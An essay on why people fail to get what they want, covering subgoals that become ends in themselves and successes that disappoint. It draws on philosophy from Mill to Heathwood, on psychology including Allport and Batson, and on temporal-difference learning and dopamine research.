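# Why People Fail to Get What They Want: Subgoals That Become Ends and Success That Disappoints

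## What it means for a subgoal to become an end, and for success to disappoint

Most of the goals people pursue are subgoals, which they adopt as steps towards other goals. Someone saves money to stop working early, or studies chemistry to become a doctor. A person can keep wanting a subgoal after it has stopped serving its purpose, like a saver who reaches old age with a fortune and still cannot bear to spend it. A different problem occurs when a person gets exactly what they set out to get, but the experience falls short of what they expected.

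Whether a subgoal has become an end depends on what a person goes on wanting, while whether success disappoints depends on how the person feels, so either can happen without the other.

### Final and instrumental desires

A final desire (or terminal goal) is a desire for something for its own sake. An instrumental desire is a desire for something only because the person expects it to bring something else. The word "only" matters because people often want the same thing in both ways. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) gives pleasure, the welfare of one's children and the success of a favourite sports team as plausible objects of final desire. In its example of a desire that is both final and instrumental, a father wants his child to do well for the child's own sake, and also because he would lose sleep otherwise. He would still want the child to do well if his insomnia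 were cured.

The same encyclopedia's entry on altruism, *Empirical Approaches to Altruism*, describes how one desire can cause another. A desire for an espresso, combined with a belief that the best espresso is on Main Street, causes a desire to go to Main Street, which can combine with another belief to cause a third desire. The chain has to start with a final desire, or it would run in a circle or go back forever. The entry counts a desire as instrumental if practical reasoning "produced or sustained" it. When a subgoal has become an end, reasoning about means produced the desire but no longer sustains it, so the classification here depends on what sustains the desire now.

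Promotion occurs when a person comes to want a subgoal for its own sake, so that the desire survives when the subgoal no longer serves its purpose. It is similar to what the psychologist Gordon Allport called "functional autonomy", in which a motive persists after the motive it grew from has gone. Promotion need not be bad. According to one theory in the encyclopedia's entry on desire, a small child first wants its mother's presence because she brings food and dry clothes. Through repeated reward, the child comes to want her presence for itself, a change few people would want to reverse.

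Some desires look instrumental but are what philosophers call realizer desires. For example, a person who wants to be civil, and so wants not to shout at a drunk in the street, regards keeping quiet as an instance of civility, not a means to it. Because a realizer desire involves no means, there is no link between means and end that could fail.

### What a means is worth

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* (2007), a post by a writer on rationality and artificial intelligence, sets the distinction out in a small piece of decision theory. List the possible outcomes. Give each a worth, U, and for each action estimate the probability of each outcome if one takes that action. The value of an action, or of a means, *m*, is then the sum over all outcomes *o*:

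V(*m*) = Σ P(*o* | *m*) × U(*o*)

In Yudkowsky's example, a sister has pneumonia. Her survival is worth 1 and her death 0. She has a 0.9 chance of living with penicillin and a 0.3 chance without it, so giving the drug has an expected value of 0.9 and withholding it 0.3. Penicillin has no worth of its own, and its value depends entirely on the belief that it makes her more likely to live. Someone who came to think that penicillin causes pneumonia would stop wanting to give it, even if they cared about the sister just as much as before.

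Suppose someone wants money only for free time. Free time is worth 10 to them, everything else is worth 0, and they think money has a 0.6 chance of bringing free time. Money is then worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6. (This assumes they would have no chance of free time without the money. If they had a 0.2 chance anyway, the money would add only 4.) If the chance of money bringing free time falls to 0, money should be worth 0 to them.

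A person who gets the money and then the free time has gained 10, not 16, because the 6 is the money's value as a means to the free time. Arbital's *Terminal versus instrumental goals / values / preferences* points out that adding up instrumental values risks counting the same value twice. Once money is promoted to an end, the sum changes, because money then has worth of its own.

A final desire, one for something wanted for its own sake, can still be outweighed by other desires. Yudkowsky gives the example of a sister whose recovery would somehow cause a black hole to swallow the Earth. Her brother would let her die, but it would be odd to conclude that he had only ever wanted her alive as a means to something else. The formula assigns value to whole outcomes, so her survival keeps its value even though the loss of the Earth outweighs it.

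### Cutting the link

One test that follows from the formula is whether a person keeps pursuing the subgoal after learning that it no longer serves its purpose. Suppose the person in the example reaches a point in their career where extra pay comes only with extra hours, so more money can no longer bring any free time. When money was worth 6 to them, they would accept a burden of 5 to get it. Now they should refuse. If they keep accepting such burdens as if money were still worth 6, they have promoted the subgoal.

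In everyday planning, people usually drop a subgoal when it no longer serves their goal. Yudkowsky describes a man about to drive to the supermarket for chocolate who hears on the radio that an earthquake has destroyed the stock. He takes the car keys back out of his pocket. He doesn't stay to open and close the car door just because opening it was a step in the plan.

Social psychologists have used the same logic in the laboratory to find out whether people ever help others for the others' sake. In-Mind's *Altruism*, an article by some of these researchers, explains it with a student who seems fascinated by a course but may really be after a good grade. It helps to check whether the student is still interested once the grades are in. If so, the grade was not what the student ultimately wanted. Asking the student is not enough, because people often do not know their final goals or will not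 admit to them, and neither is watching the student work, because interest and ambition produce the same behaviour.

In the best-known experiment of this kind, published by Daniel Batson and colleagues in 1981, students watched a woman called Elaine apparently receiving electric shocks and had the chance to take her place. A questionnaire led some of them to think that Elaine was very like them, which raised their empathy. If they refused to take her place, some students could leave at once, while others would have to watch eight more rounds. If people help only to end their own distress, they should help less when they can easily leave. Students with low empathy did help less in that case, but those with high empathy still helped at a high rate.

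Critics replied that a student who felt empathy for Elaine might expect to be haunted by her after leaving, and so would not see leaving as an escape from the distress. A later experiment, by Stocks and colleagues in 2009, varied how easily participants expected to put the victim out of their thoughts, and empathy was still associated with helping. The altruism entry adds that participants may also believe in a God who watches and punishes, and a sealed envelope would not remove that motive. So if people keep helping, this rules out only the particular end that the experimenter has disconnected from helping, and other ends may remain.

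The saver who cannot spend raises the same difficulty, because money also brings security and standing, and a person may keep earning for either. *Knowing what you want is a prerequisite to getting what you want* (nwthomas, 2011) gives a personal example. The writer kept meditating in a half-lotus position despite considerable pain and stopped only after a knee injury. By the writer's own account, the posture served an image of "spiritual purity" absorbed from the surrounding culture, though from outside it looks like a means that had become an end. This is one person's recollection and proves little, but many other subgoals that appear to have become ends may also be serving some further goal.

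Habit is a second rival explanation. The altruism entry reports a proposal by Gęsiarz and Crockett (2015) that some behaviour comes from a system that repeats actions that were rewarded in the past, even when the reward has gone. Someone who drives to the old office on a Saturday by mistake has no final desire to be there. On a common philosophical account of desire, wanting something means being disposed to take whatever actions one believes will bring it about. This suggests a way to tell habit from a final desire: a person who wants money for itself will abandon the old action for an unfamiliar one that pays better, while a person acting from habit will repeat the old one.

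Even a perfect result shows only that a person now wants something for its own sake. Batson's students, for example, may have cared about people like Elaine all along. Showing that a subgoal became an end also requires evidence that the desire once rose and fell with how useful its object was, and later stopped doing so.

### Four failures

We can use those tools to separate four things that people tend to confuse when they say someone "got what they wanted and it wasn't worth it".

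In promotion, a person keeps pursuing a means after it has stopped serving its purpose. This failure is slightly peculiar because the person's attitudes need not be inconsistent afterwards. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* separates whether someone has reason to hold an attitude from whether it fits with their other attitudes, and the attitudes of someone who now wants money for itself can fit together. They have failed only by the standard of the purpose they began with. How often this happens to individuals is an open question. In *Lost Purposes* (2007), Yudkowsky writes that he rarely sees people lose track of plans they made themselves, and he attributes most of the trouble to organisations. He imagines a worker who is paid each time a car door opens and has no reason to care whether anybody reaches the supermarket. This falls under Goodhart's law,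 that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it their target, but it isn't promotion, because the worker still opens doors as a means to getting paid.

A different failure occurs when a person achieves the means but not the end. Our earner gets the money but has no more free time than before. This may be a mistake, if the true chance that the money would lead to free time was 0.1 and not 0.6. It may also be bad luck, because even at a true chance of 0.6, four in ten people who get the money will not get the free time, though all ten chose sensibly. We cannot tell which it was from one person's disappointment.

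Other people reach the end and find the feeling weaker or briefer than they expected. The psychologists Wilson and Gilbert (2005) stress that someone deciding what to work for has to predict how strong a feeling will be and how long it will last, as well as whether it will be pleasant. A buyer may be right that a new car will please them but wrong about how long. If they expect a pleasure of strength 2 to last five months and it lasts only one, they get a total of 2 instead of 10, and might have been happier spending the money on something else. Wilson and Gilbert call the tendency to overestimate the strength or duration of such feelings the impact bias.

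Both cases produce an experience gap, the difference between the experience a person expected from a goal and the experience that followed. A person whose means didn't produce free time needs a better way to get it, but a better way won't help someone who got free time and found it disappointing.

In the remaining case, people want the thing itself rather than the feeling it brings, so a disappointing success may not be a failure. In *Not for the Sake of Happiness (Alone)* (2007), Yudkowsky recalls the futurist Greg Stock predicting pills that would simulate the joy of scientific discovery and feel better than the real thing. Yudkowsky replied that he would make sure never to take them, because he wanted to make real discoveries. A pleasant feeling can follow an act without being the reason for it. A writer, for example, may take a painkiller mainly so she can finish a page, even though it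 also relieves her headache. If a scientist who wants the discovery itself makes it and feels flat when she expected elation, she has an experience gap but still has what she wanted.

How to read the evidence on disappointment depends heavily on how large this group is, and the sources differ on that. Wilson and Gilbert (2003) argue that people who ask about their future really want to know how happy they will be, and that questions about marriage or children are often stand-ins for that one. If so, nearly every experience gap is a real loss. Yudkowsky's refusal of the pill is good evidence that at least one person wants something besides feelings, though he would place no value on beautiful pictures that nobody ever saw. Most large goals are probably mixed, like the father's wish for his child. A low score on a happiness questionnaire then shows that part of the goal went unmet, but not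 how large that part was.

### Why evidence for one failure is not evidence for another

A subgoal can become an end without leading to disappointment, and the reverse is also possible. A miser can want money for its own sake and enjoy every coin. Someone who wanted money for the free time it would bring can get that time, find it dull, and lose interest in money. The case most likely to mislead is a person who gets the money, gets no free time, and sets out to earn more. They may still want money only as a means, and mistakenly believe that the next sum will bring the free time the last one did not. Disappointment followed by more striving therefore doesn't establish that money has become an end. The test is whether the person would still want money if it could no longer lead to free time.

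Each research method covers only part of this. Philosophical argument can show that promotion makes sense as a change of mind, but not how common it is. In animal experiments, researchers control the whole history of a learned reward and can cleanly cut its link to food. Some of these experiments also separate "wanting", the pull of a reward, from "liking", the pleasure of receiving it. Experiments in which people earn points or money can show them working for tokens beyond the point where the tokens are useful, though usually within a single session. Forecasting studies compare predicted with reported feelings, so they measure the experience gap but not final desires. Studies that follow people for years after a success also measure how long the feeling lasts. An organisation's records can show a measure displacing a purpose, but seldom what any employee wanted for its own sake. Researchers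 can set a machine's training history and then change its surroundings at will, so trained machines are very well suited to the test of cutting the link, but they reveal nothing about disappointment.

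## Philosophers and early psychologists on means that become ends

In *Utilitarianism* (1863), the philosopher John Stuart Mill held that happiness, by which he meant pleasure and the absence of pain, is the only thing people desire as an end. But some people want to be virtuous whether or not it does them any good, and some want money they will never spend. These desires looked like counterexamples to his ethics, so he had to explain how means become ends.

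### How money becomes part of happiness

Mill explained this by association. Money in itself is no more desirable than "any heap of glittering pebbles", and people first want it for what it buys. Because money leads to so many satisfactions, they come to associate it with all of them, until they want it for itself. Mill noticed that the desire to own money is often stronger than the desire to use it, and can keep growing as the owner's other desires fade. This is good but not conclusive evidence of promotion, since an old man with few other desires may still want money for security. Power and fame become ends in the same way, though Mill thought that they, unlike money, also give some immediate pleasure from the start.

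Mill fit this into his theory by saying that money can become part of happiness, as can virtue. For people who love music, enjoying it is part of their happiness rather than a means to it. On this account, the miser still wants happiness, but having money has become part of what happiness is for him.

An obvious difficulty is that coins are not pleasures, so if happiness consists of pleasures, money cannot be part of it, though the pleasure of owning money can. But if the miser wants the coins for the sake of that pleasure, money is again a means, only a more direct one. Mill replied that desiring a thing and finding the idea of it pleasant are one psychological fact with two names, so the pleasure is not a further end for which the thing is desired. He thought that anyone who observed themselves carefully would agree, and expected hardly any dispute.

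Even if Mill was right about that, success would not necessarily bring pleasure, because the pleasure he had in mind comes from the thought of having the thing. He was careful to write that someone who loves money "is made, or thinks he would be made, happy" by owning it, which leaves room for an experience gap.

Mill also recognised that people can pursue a purpose from habit after the pleasure has faded. He wrote that the will begins as an offshoot of desire but can detach itself, so that we sometimes want a thing only because we are used to pursuing it. He could therefore explain the miser either by a new desire, with its own pleasures, or by a habit that has outlived the desire behind it.

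He thought it fortunate that we can acquire new desires, because our original pleasures are few and the acquired ones last longer and can be more intense. He objected to the love of money, power and fame because it often makes people harmful to others, whereas the love of virtue makes them useful. He would tolerate the love of money until it did more harm than good.

The German sociologist Georg Simmel, in *Philosophy of Money* (1900), added a practical reason for the change. People have limited attention, and keeping the final purpose in mind leaves less of it for the task at hand. The best way to reach an end is therefore often to treat the means as if it were the end. Simmel thought this happens more as the chain of means gets longer, and that money is the extreme case because it has no qualities that tie it to a particular use. He thought money became an end less easily in ancient Greece,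 where land was the secure form of wealth, because people used money mostly to buy things to consume and so it stayed close to its purpose.

Simmel's argument explains why people stop thinking about a purpose, but not why they would stop needing one. A carpenter may think only about the joint she is cutting and still stop when the customer cancels the order. Simmel also had a more general reason for thinking that treating means as ends is less irrational than it looks. He argued that every goal, once reached, turns out to be a stage on the way to another, so the ends that people contrast with "mere means" are not really final either.

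### Allport and the independence of adult motives

By the 1930s, most psychologists who had taken up the question traced adult motives to a few inborn ones. William McDougall, for instance, thought that an enthusiastic collector of bric-a-brac, a kindly old philanthropist and the mother of a large family were all driven by the parental instinct. In *The Functional Autonomy of Motives*, Gordon Allport (1937) replied that adult motives are far too varied to be explained this way. He argued that whatever drives a person must be active in the present, and that adult motives grow out of earlier ones but no longer depend on them, just as a tree grows from a seed that no longer feeds it.

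Allport started from Robert Woodworth's claim in *Dynamic Psychology* (1918) that mechanisms can become drives. Woodworth defined a mechanism as a course of behaviour that brings about some adjustment, and a drive as what sets mechanisms going. A hungry person, for example, may have to take many steps before eating. At first the person takes each step only to get food. Over time, the person starts wanting to do some of them for their own sake, regardless of hunger.

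Allport's best-known example is a former sailor who first went to sea to earn a living. He is now a wealthy banker, so the original motive has gone, but he longs for the sea more than ever. A miser may have learned thrift while desperately poor, and grows more miserly long after the need has passed. A good workman cannot bring himself to do a slipshod job, even when careful work loses him money and nobody praises him for it.

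In each case Allport removed the original motive and pointed out that the desire remained, but another motive could have replaced it. The banker may miss the company of a crew or being young, and McDougall could say that some other instinct had replaced hunger. Allport was more thorough with the example of a mother who did not want her child. At first she looks after it because she fears the neighbours and the law, or hopes for support in old age. Years later the child is a disgrace and drains her money, the neighbours criticise her for indulging him, and the law no longer requires her to care for him, but she still stands by him. Allport had now removed every motive he had listed, though he was describing a type of mother and not someone he had studied.

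He also collected evidence from experiments, much of it on animals. J. D. Dodgson trained hungry rats to perform a habit and found that they often went on performing it after eating their fill. H. C. Gilhousen trained rats to take a long, difficult path to a goal, and for a time they kept using it even after learning a short, easy one. W. C. Olson put collodion, a syrupy liquid that dries to a film, on rats' ears to make them scratch, and repeated the treatment four days later. A month after the experiment began, the rats were still making many cleaning movements, although Olson found no sign of irritation under a microscope.

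Allport even included a mollusc that burrows in time with the tide and keeps up the rhythm for several days in a laboratory, though this hardly seems to involve a motive. Dodgson's experiment comes closest to showing a means becoming an end, because a full stomach removes the need that the habit served. But habit would explain that result equally well. Later experimenters devised better ways of separating habits from goals.

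The human experiments that Allport cited are more relevant. People remember interrupted tasks better than completed ones, and will return to an interrupted task despite considerable opposition, even when it is trivial and they took it up casually. Allport also reported industrial research in which workers who had sped up to earn a special incentive kept up the faster pace after the incentive ended. He attributed this to habit, but the workers may equally have feared what would happen if they slowed down.

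McDougall had already raised the most awkward objection to Woodworth. If mechanisms become drives through practice, the habits we have practised most should drive us hardest. Yet almost every adult has perfected walking, speaking and getting dressed, and almost nobody is driven to do them; people walk, for example, to get somewhere.

Allport accepted this and changed the theory. He now said that a skill drives a person only while they are still learning it. A small child learning to walk does it for its own sake, and someone learning to drive a car is eager to master it, but once the skill is automatic it goes back to serving other motives. Lifelong interests are the ones nobody can finish. A scholar never runs out of problems and a craftsman's work is never perfect, so they are always a little dissatisfied, and Allport thought this dissatisfaction kept them going.

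The reply is ingenious, and it suits the miser well, since no sum of money is ever complete. It explains some of Allport's own evidence less well. Dodgson's and Gilhousen's rats had already learned what they went on doing, so by the revised theory their habits should not have been motivating in themselves. A phobia, which Allport also counted as functionally autonomous, is not an unfinished skill either. In a footnote he allowed that some people like walking, or talking for its own sake, though they perfected these skills long ago. His later definition, which Tarabay and Teunisse (2020) quote from a book he published in 1961, requires the tensions in the new motive to differ in kind from those in the old one. A banker whose longing for the sea has nothing to do with earning a living meets that standard, but it isn't obvious that a rat that keeps to a familiar path does.

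Allport thought the process was healthy and necessary for growing up, because a child starts life completely selfish and would stay that way if its motives could not change into new ones. A student who takes a course because it comes at a convenient hour may end up absorbed in the subject for life, and a professional hostess may grow fond of a role that once irked her. Allport knew that phobias and compulsions persist in the same way and are very hard to shift, and he mentioned a prisoner who comes to love his shackles. But he saw these as drawbacks of a process that people could not do without, and he never suggests in his paper that a motive is defective because it has outlived its origin.

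### The case for wanting things for themselves

Whether promotion is irrational depends partly on whether a person is better off with more final ends or fewer. In *Taking Ourselves Seriously*, the philosopher Harry Frankfurt (2005) considered someone who wants everything for the sake of something else. He thought this person could stay busy but could not be fully satisfied, because nothing they reached would feel like a real achievement. People need final ends, and in Frankfurt's view they get them from what they love. Love in his sense doesn't rest on reasons. Children are valuable to their parents because their parents love them, rather than the other way around.

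If that is right, there is nothing wrong with a scholar who loves her subject and cannot say what it is for. But Frankfurt's argument does not tell anyone which final ends to have, and it gives a person who already has plenty no reason to want another. Richard Moran (2007) reviewed a book in which Frankfurt made a similar case. In *Review Essay on The Reasons of Love*, he doubted that final ends need to give a life as much unity as Frankfurt wanted. The same person can care about tennis and global warming, and take pride in a job while dreaming of a different life. Moran also thought that people can give reasons for what they care about by describing what they find in it and how it connects with their other values, without having to prove that everyone else should care too. By that standard, we can reasonably ask a miser what he sees in money, and it matters whether he has an answer.

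Frankfurt held that nobody can begin or stop loving something just by deciding to. In *Choosing Ends*, David Schmidtz (2008) argued that someone can still have a reason to acquire a final end. He separated the reason for choosing an end from the reason for pursuing it once chosen. In his example, a teenager called Kate has no idea what to do with her life and badly wants to settle on a career. She chooses medicine, and in time comes to care about surgery for its own sake. Settling on a career was her reason for choosing surgery, but it cannot be her reason for pursuing surgery now, because she has already settled on one.

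Schmidtz called a goal like Kate's a maieutic end, from the Greek for midwifery, because a person achieves it by giving birth to other ends. He thought all such goals serve the general goal of finding something to live for. This let him argue that a chain of reasons need not stop at an end that a person just happens to have. We begin with an instinct to survive, and having something to live for strengthens that instinct. So we have a reason to acquire final ends, and once we have them, we have a reason to survive so that we can pursue them. The reasoning is circular, but Schmidtz thought this harmless because whether a career strengthens someone's will to live is a question of fact.

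His own love of writing is closer to promotion than Kate's story is. He wrote that he may have cultivated it because it would help him get a university job, but that it would be implausible to deny that he could still want to write after he retired. If the desire survives retirement, writing has become an end. A person can foresee this and still have good reason to let it happen.

Nate Soares, in *Dark Arts of Rationality*, went further and recommended turning means into ends on purpose. He imagined a young woman who wants to be a rock star for the fame, money and lifestyle, in a world where she can become one only by making good music. While she treats the music as a means, she schedules her practice, cuts corners when her willpower fails and writes trite songs. If she comes to love making music for its own sake, she plays in every spare hour and writes far better songs. Since people can't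 simply decide to put as much effort into a means as into an end, Soares concluded that she should adopt making good music as one of her final goals.

Whether she should depends on what happens if the plan fails. Suppose that she values fame at 10 and everything else at 0. If she has a 0.1 chance of fame when she grinds through her practice and a 0.3 chance when she loves it, the change is worth 3 − 1 = 2 to her. But there is now a 0.7 chance that she will not become famous and will go on playing anyway, perhaps for years. If those years would be a loss of 2 by her present standards, the expected loss is 1.4 and she should still make the change, but if they would be a loss of 4, the expected loss is 2.8 and she should not. She has to do this calculation beforehand, because once she has made the change she will no longer see those years as a loss.

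Soares's evidence is an invented musician and his own experience that people who love programming get better at it. By "terminal goals" he meant things that feel like ends and need no justification, which is a looser standard than requiring the desire to survive once its purpose is gone. The musician could perhaps get the same benefit by losing herself in her practice, as Simmel described, and still give up the day she learned that music would never make her famous. Soares has since disclaimed the essay, saying that people can get all the benefits without deceiving themselves. But loving music for itself doesn't require a false belief. The self-deception was mainly in other parts of his advice, such as holding beliefs he knew were false because they made him work harder.

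### The miser

In the same essay, Soares called it "silly" to treat money as a final goal. He had met people who stared blankly when asked what they would do with plenty of time and no money worries. Yet the miser seems to have done what Soares recommended to the musician. A person who enjoys saving for its own sake will probably save more than one who has to force himself, and treating saving as an end serves the miser well while he is still building up what he needs.

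Once a man who wants to keep his money has enough, his new end conflicts with his old one, because he has to give some of the money up to get anything from it. The musician doesn't have this problem, since she can love music and still enjoy fame if it arrives. This seems to me the main difference between the two cases, and the same conflict would arise with any means that people use up in reaching the end.

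A miser might answer that he no longer has the old end, so he is not failing at anything. Frankfurt offers one way to test that, by distinguishing caring about something from merely wanting it. Someone who cares about a thing wants to go on wanting it, whereas he would not mind losing an idle desire to flick away a crumb. Frankfurt also thought that a person's will is not free when a desire he would rather not act on, such as envy, controls him. A miser who lies awake wishing he could bring himself to spend is in that position, and can criticise his own desire without anyone else's help. But this criticism does not apply to a miser who is wholehearted about his money.

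Schmidtz described a chess grandmaster who is perfectly satisfied with a life of chess, partly because he is losing the capacity to care about anything else. Had he chosen differently, he might have had more to live for, and if he ever tires of chess he will have nothing. Schmidtz also thought that a good final end should stretch a person's abilities. He cited Frankfurt's remark that a life spent pressing a button would be less meaningful than one of complex and varied activity, even if the button did more good. Making a fortune can be as demanding as chess, but guarding one is closer to pressing the button. Schmidtz was cautious about such judgements because the risks of a single-minded life do not always come about. He noted that the mathematician Paul Erdős, who had no home and no hobbies, published around fifteen hundred papers.

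So promotion is not irrational in itself. But a particular miser may be acting against other things he still wants, living a worse life than he could have had, or, as Mill worried, harming the people around him. More recently, C. Thi Nguyen has described a related danger he calls value capture, in which people let an institution's simplified measure replace their own richer values.

### Whether getting what one wants should feel good

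Schmidtz observed in passing that if we did not care about achieving our ends independently of happiness, "there would be nothing in the achievement to be happy about." The argument goes back to Joseph Butler, an English clergyman, who used it in his *Fifteen Sermons* of 1726 against the view that people only want their own pleasure. Butler pointed out that a hungry person gets pleasure from eating food but not from swallowing a stone, because the person has an appetite for food and none for stones. The pleasure of getting something therefore depends on a desire for the thing itself, and someone who wanted only pleasure would have little to be pleased about.

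Butler overstated his case. Henry Sidgwick, in *The Methods of Ethics* (first published in 1874), replied that many pleasures, such as those of smell and sight, come without any prior desire. Elliott Sober, in *Hedonism and Butler's Stone* (1992), found a more serious gap in the argument. Butler showed that a hungry person wants food, but the person might want it only as a means to pleasure, even though the desire comes before the pleasure of eating.

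Butler's argument still applies to achievements, because the pleasure people take in an achievement, unlike their pleasure in the scent of a hedge, usually depends on their having wanted the achievement. Sidgwick concluded from this that people who think too much about their own pleasure tend to get less of it, because they never become absorbed in anything else. He called this the paradox of hedonism. But it doesn't follow from Butler's argument that people who get what they want will be pleased, because a desire can be necessary for a pleasure without being enough to produce it.

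Sidgwick knew that getting what we want can disappoint us. What we desire, he wrote, may turn out to be a "Dead Sea apple", a legendary fruit that looked delicious but turned to ashes when eaten. More often, success partly matches what we expected but still falls well short. He concluded that a person's good is closer to what they would want if they could perfectly foresee, emotionally as well as intellectually, what having it would be like than to whatever they happen to want. On this view, a disappointed person wanted the wrong thing, or wanted it too much, because they foresaw it badly.

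That is plausible for someone who buys a house by the sea for the calm and finds the wind unbearable, but less so for the scientist in the previous section who makes a real discovery and feels flat. She could have known exactly how flat she would feel and still have wanted to make the discovery. Sidgwick's test depends on what a person would want after an accurate forecast, which may not always be what feels best.

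The best-known argument that people want more than experiences is Robert Nozick's experience machine, in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). Nozick asked his readers to imagine a machine that could give them any experience they liked. They would float in a tank with electrodes attached to their brains, believing that they were writing a great novel or making a friend, and would come out briefly every two years to choose the next two years' experiences. Nozick thought that most of us would refuse to plug in. He suggested that we want to do certain things, not just have the experience of doing them. He also suggested that we want to be a certain sort of person, and he thought the question of what someone in the tank is like has no answer.

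Some of the reluctance may come from distrust of the machine or a preference for the life people already have, rather than from concern for reality. In *If You Like It, Does It Matter If It's Real?* (2010), Felipe De Brigard asked students to imagine that they were already in a machine and could leave for real life. Close to half of those who were told nothing about that life chose to stay. If all that mattered to them was reality, they should have left. Still, many did want to leave, and Nozick needs only the claim that some people want something besides experiences. His argument does not show that experiences are unimportant, or that people who feel nothing when they succeed have lost nothing. Surveys that ask people to choose between happiness and other things are a better guide to how many would give up happiness for something else.

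Disappointing success is a problem for philosophers who think that a person's life goes well to the extent that they get what they want. On the simplest version of this theory, someone who gets exactly what they wanted has benefited, even if it makes them miserable. Chris Heathwood, who defends a desire theory, gives one of his replies in *The Problem of Defective Desires* (2005). He argues that satisfying an ill-informed desire can be good in itself but bad on the whole, because it leads to the frustration of many other desires. For example, someone who buys a house by the sea gets the house they wanted, but may then spend every day wanting the wind to stop.

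Heathwood also held that a desire counts only if the person still has it when it comes true. Richard Brandt had given the example of a man who as a child wanted to ride a roller coaster on his fiftieth birthday, but who has lost interest by the time he turns fifty. The ride would satisfy his old desire but do him no good. Many disappointing successes may be like this. A person might work towards a position for twenty years and find on the first morning that they no longer want it, so at no time do they both want the position and have it.

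In *Desire Satisfactionism and Hedonism* (2006), Heathwood argued that an experience is pleasant because the person wants it for its own sake while having it. He also thought that the most plausible desire theory counts a desire as satisfied when the person believes that it has come true. Someone who has what they want, knows it and still wants it is then, in that respect, already enjoying it, even if they aren't elated. This is a good account of quiet satisfaction, but the theory also has to count people in Nozick's machine as well off, because they too believe that they have what they want.

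In a later paper, *Which Desires Are Relevant to Well-Being?* (2019), Heathwood distinguished two senses of wanting. A person can want something merely by being disposed to pursue it, as with a dull duty, or by finding it genuinely attractive. He argued that only desires of the second kind contribute to how well a life goes. This matters for promotion because a miser could keep pursuing money after it had stopped appealing to him. By Heathwood's standard, each new coin would then do him no good in itself, even though he would still be getting what he was working for.

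## Why a limited planner attaches value to its subgoals

Mill and Allport wrote about means turning into ends, but said less about why minds work in a way that allows this. One possible reason is that people can't work out at every step how it serves their final purpose. So they need some way of treating subgoals as worth pursuing, and some ways are riskier than others.

### Plans too large to hold in mind

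Someone who wants to become rich has to break that goal into subgoals, and those into smaller ones, until they reach things a person can actually do, such as making a phone call. This produces a tree with the final goal at the top and actions at the bottom. A blog post, *The AI alignment problem as a consequence of the recursive nature of plans*, gives the example of a tree with 20 levels. If every goal in it splits into only two, the tree has more than a million entries.

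No one can keep all of that in mind and trace each action back to the goal it ultimately serves. So people have to "zoom in", in the post's words, forgetting most of the higher goals and concentrating on a subgoal they can act on. A student revising chemistry thinks about the exam, not about the patients she hopes to treat in ten years.

Limited memory shows that she needs a stored verdict on the exam, one she can use without repeating the reasoning. Like Simmel's point about limited attention, it doesn't show that she stops needing the purpose. When something changes, she could look just one level up the tree. If medical schools stop asking for chemistry, she only has to remember that the exam was for getting in. The danger is that the reasoning stops being sound and nothing updates the verdict.

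The post also argues, much as Soares did about his musician, that people who value being lawyers for its own sake will probably do better at it. If so, they will be over-represented among senior lawyers even if nobody's motives changed. A profession full of devoted people is therefore weak evidence that means become ends.

### How value moves back from a reward

Reinforcement learning is the branch of computer science that studies how agents learn from rewards by trial and error. One of its standard methods is temporal-difference learning, which Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto brought into psychology and biology in the early 1980s. For each state it can be in, the agent stores one number, V, which is its estimate of the total reward still to come. Later rewards count for less in this total. With a discount factor, γ, of 0.9, each extra step of delay reduces a reward's value by a tenth.

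If the numbers are right, the value of a state equals the reward on the next step plus the discounted value of the state that follows. Schultz, Dayan and Montague (1997), in *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward*, explain how an agent can use this to find its own errors. After each step it computes

δ = r + γV(next state) − V(present state)

and adds a fraction of δ, called the learning rate, to the value of the state it has just left. It doesn't have to wait for the end of the journey, because the stored value of the next state stands in for everything that comes later.

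Suppose an agent walks from a waypoint through two more states, A and B, to a goal worth 10. The discount factor is 0.9, the learning rate is 0.5, and all values start at 0.

| | Waypoint | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| After trip 1 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| After trip 2 | 0 | 2.25 | 7.5 |
| After trip 3 | 1.01 | 4.5 | 8.75 |
| After many trips | 8.1 | 9 | 10 |

On the first trip, only the last step has an unexpected result, so only B gains value. On the second, the step out of A leads to B, which now has a value of 5, so A gains 0.5 × 0.9 × 5 = 2.25. The waypoint gains no value until the third trip.

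The waypoint has never given any reward, but an agent that prefers states with higher values will now head for it. The agent can act well by comparing a few numbers, without any tree of goals. But these numbers don't show where they came from. A value of 8.1 could reflect a reward of 10 three steps away or a reward of 8.1 on the next step.

If somebody then empties the goal, the value of B falls from 10 to 5 on the next trip, but the waypoint stays at 8.1 because the step out of it still leads to a state with a value of 9. The value of A falls on the second trip. The waypoint falls only on the third, to about 7.1, after the agent has already walked to an empty goal twice.

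Dubey, Griffiths and Dayan (2022), in *The pursuit of happiness*, simulated a more extreme case. Their agent spent 100 steps in an environment of four states arranged in a line, with food at one end that gave a reward of 1 for every step the agent stayed there. With a discount factor of 0.99, the value of the food state climbs towards 100. After 50 steps, the researchers moved the food to the other end. The agent stayed where it was while its stored value for that state slowly fell, and it had still not found the food by step 100.

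An agent can avoid this by storing a map of which step leads where and how much reward each place gives. If it then learns that the goal is empty, it can work out without taking a step that the waypoint is worthless. But this takes a lot of computation in a large world, and stored values were useful because they avoided it. People clearly use something like a map sometimes. Yudkowsky's driver put his keys away when he heard about the chocolate, without first driving to an empty shop.

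A stale value falls to 0 if the agent makes enough trips, so it is not yet a promoted subgoal. It is also hard to see how the process could explain people's largest goals, because temporal-difference learning needs repetition and most doctors go through medical school only once. A student who prizes the qualification must have got that value in some other way, perhaps by reasoning or by noticing what other people admire. Someone who makes a trip only once also has little chance to correct a wrong value by experience.

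### What dopamine neurons do

*Goodhart's Imperius*, an essay based on a class taught at Center for Applied Rationality workshops in about 2017, argues that our brains train us to pursue stand-ins for what we want. In one example, a man trying to lose weight decides to weigh himself every day. High readings hurt, so looking at the scale starts to hurt too, and eventually he stops noticing the scale. The essay's evidence comes from experiments in which monkeys received juice for doing the right thing. At first their dopamine spiked when the juice arrived, but later it spiked at a "victory" screen that came before the juice. The essay calls itself "mixed/speculative", so its claims need checking against the experiments.

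In one task that Schultz and colleagues describe, a monkey had to touch a lever after a small light came on, and then got a drop of juice. Early in training, most dopamine neurons fired just after the juice. After several days, they fired when the light came on and no longer responded to the juice. If the juice failed to arrive, they fired less than usual at the moment it was due. This pattern matches δ, which is positive for an unexpected reward, zero for a fully predicted one, and negative when an expected reward is missing.

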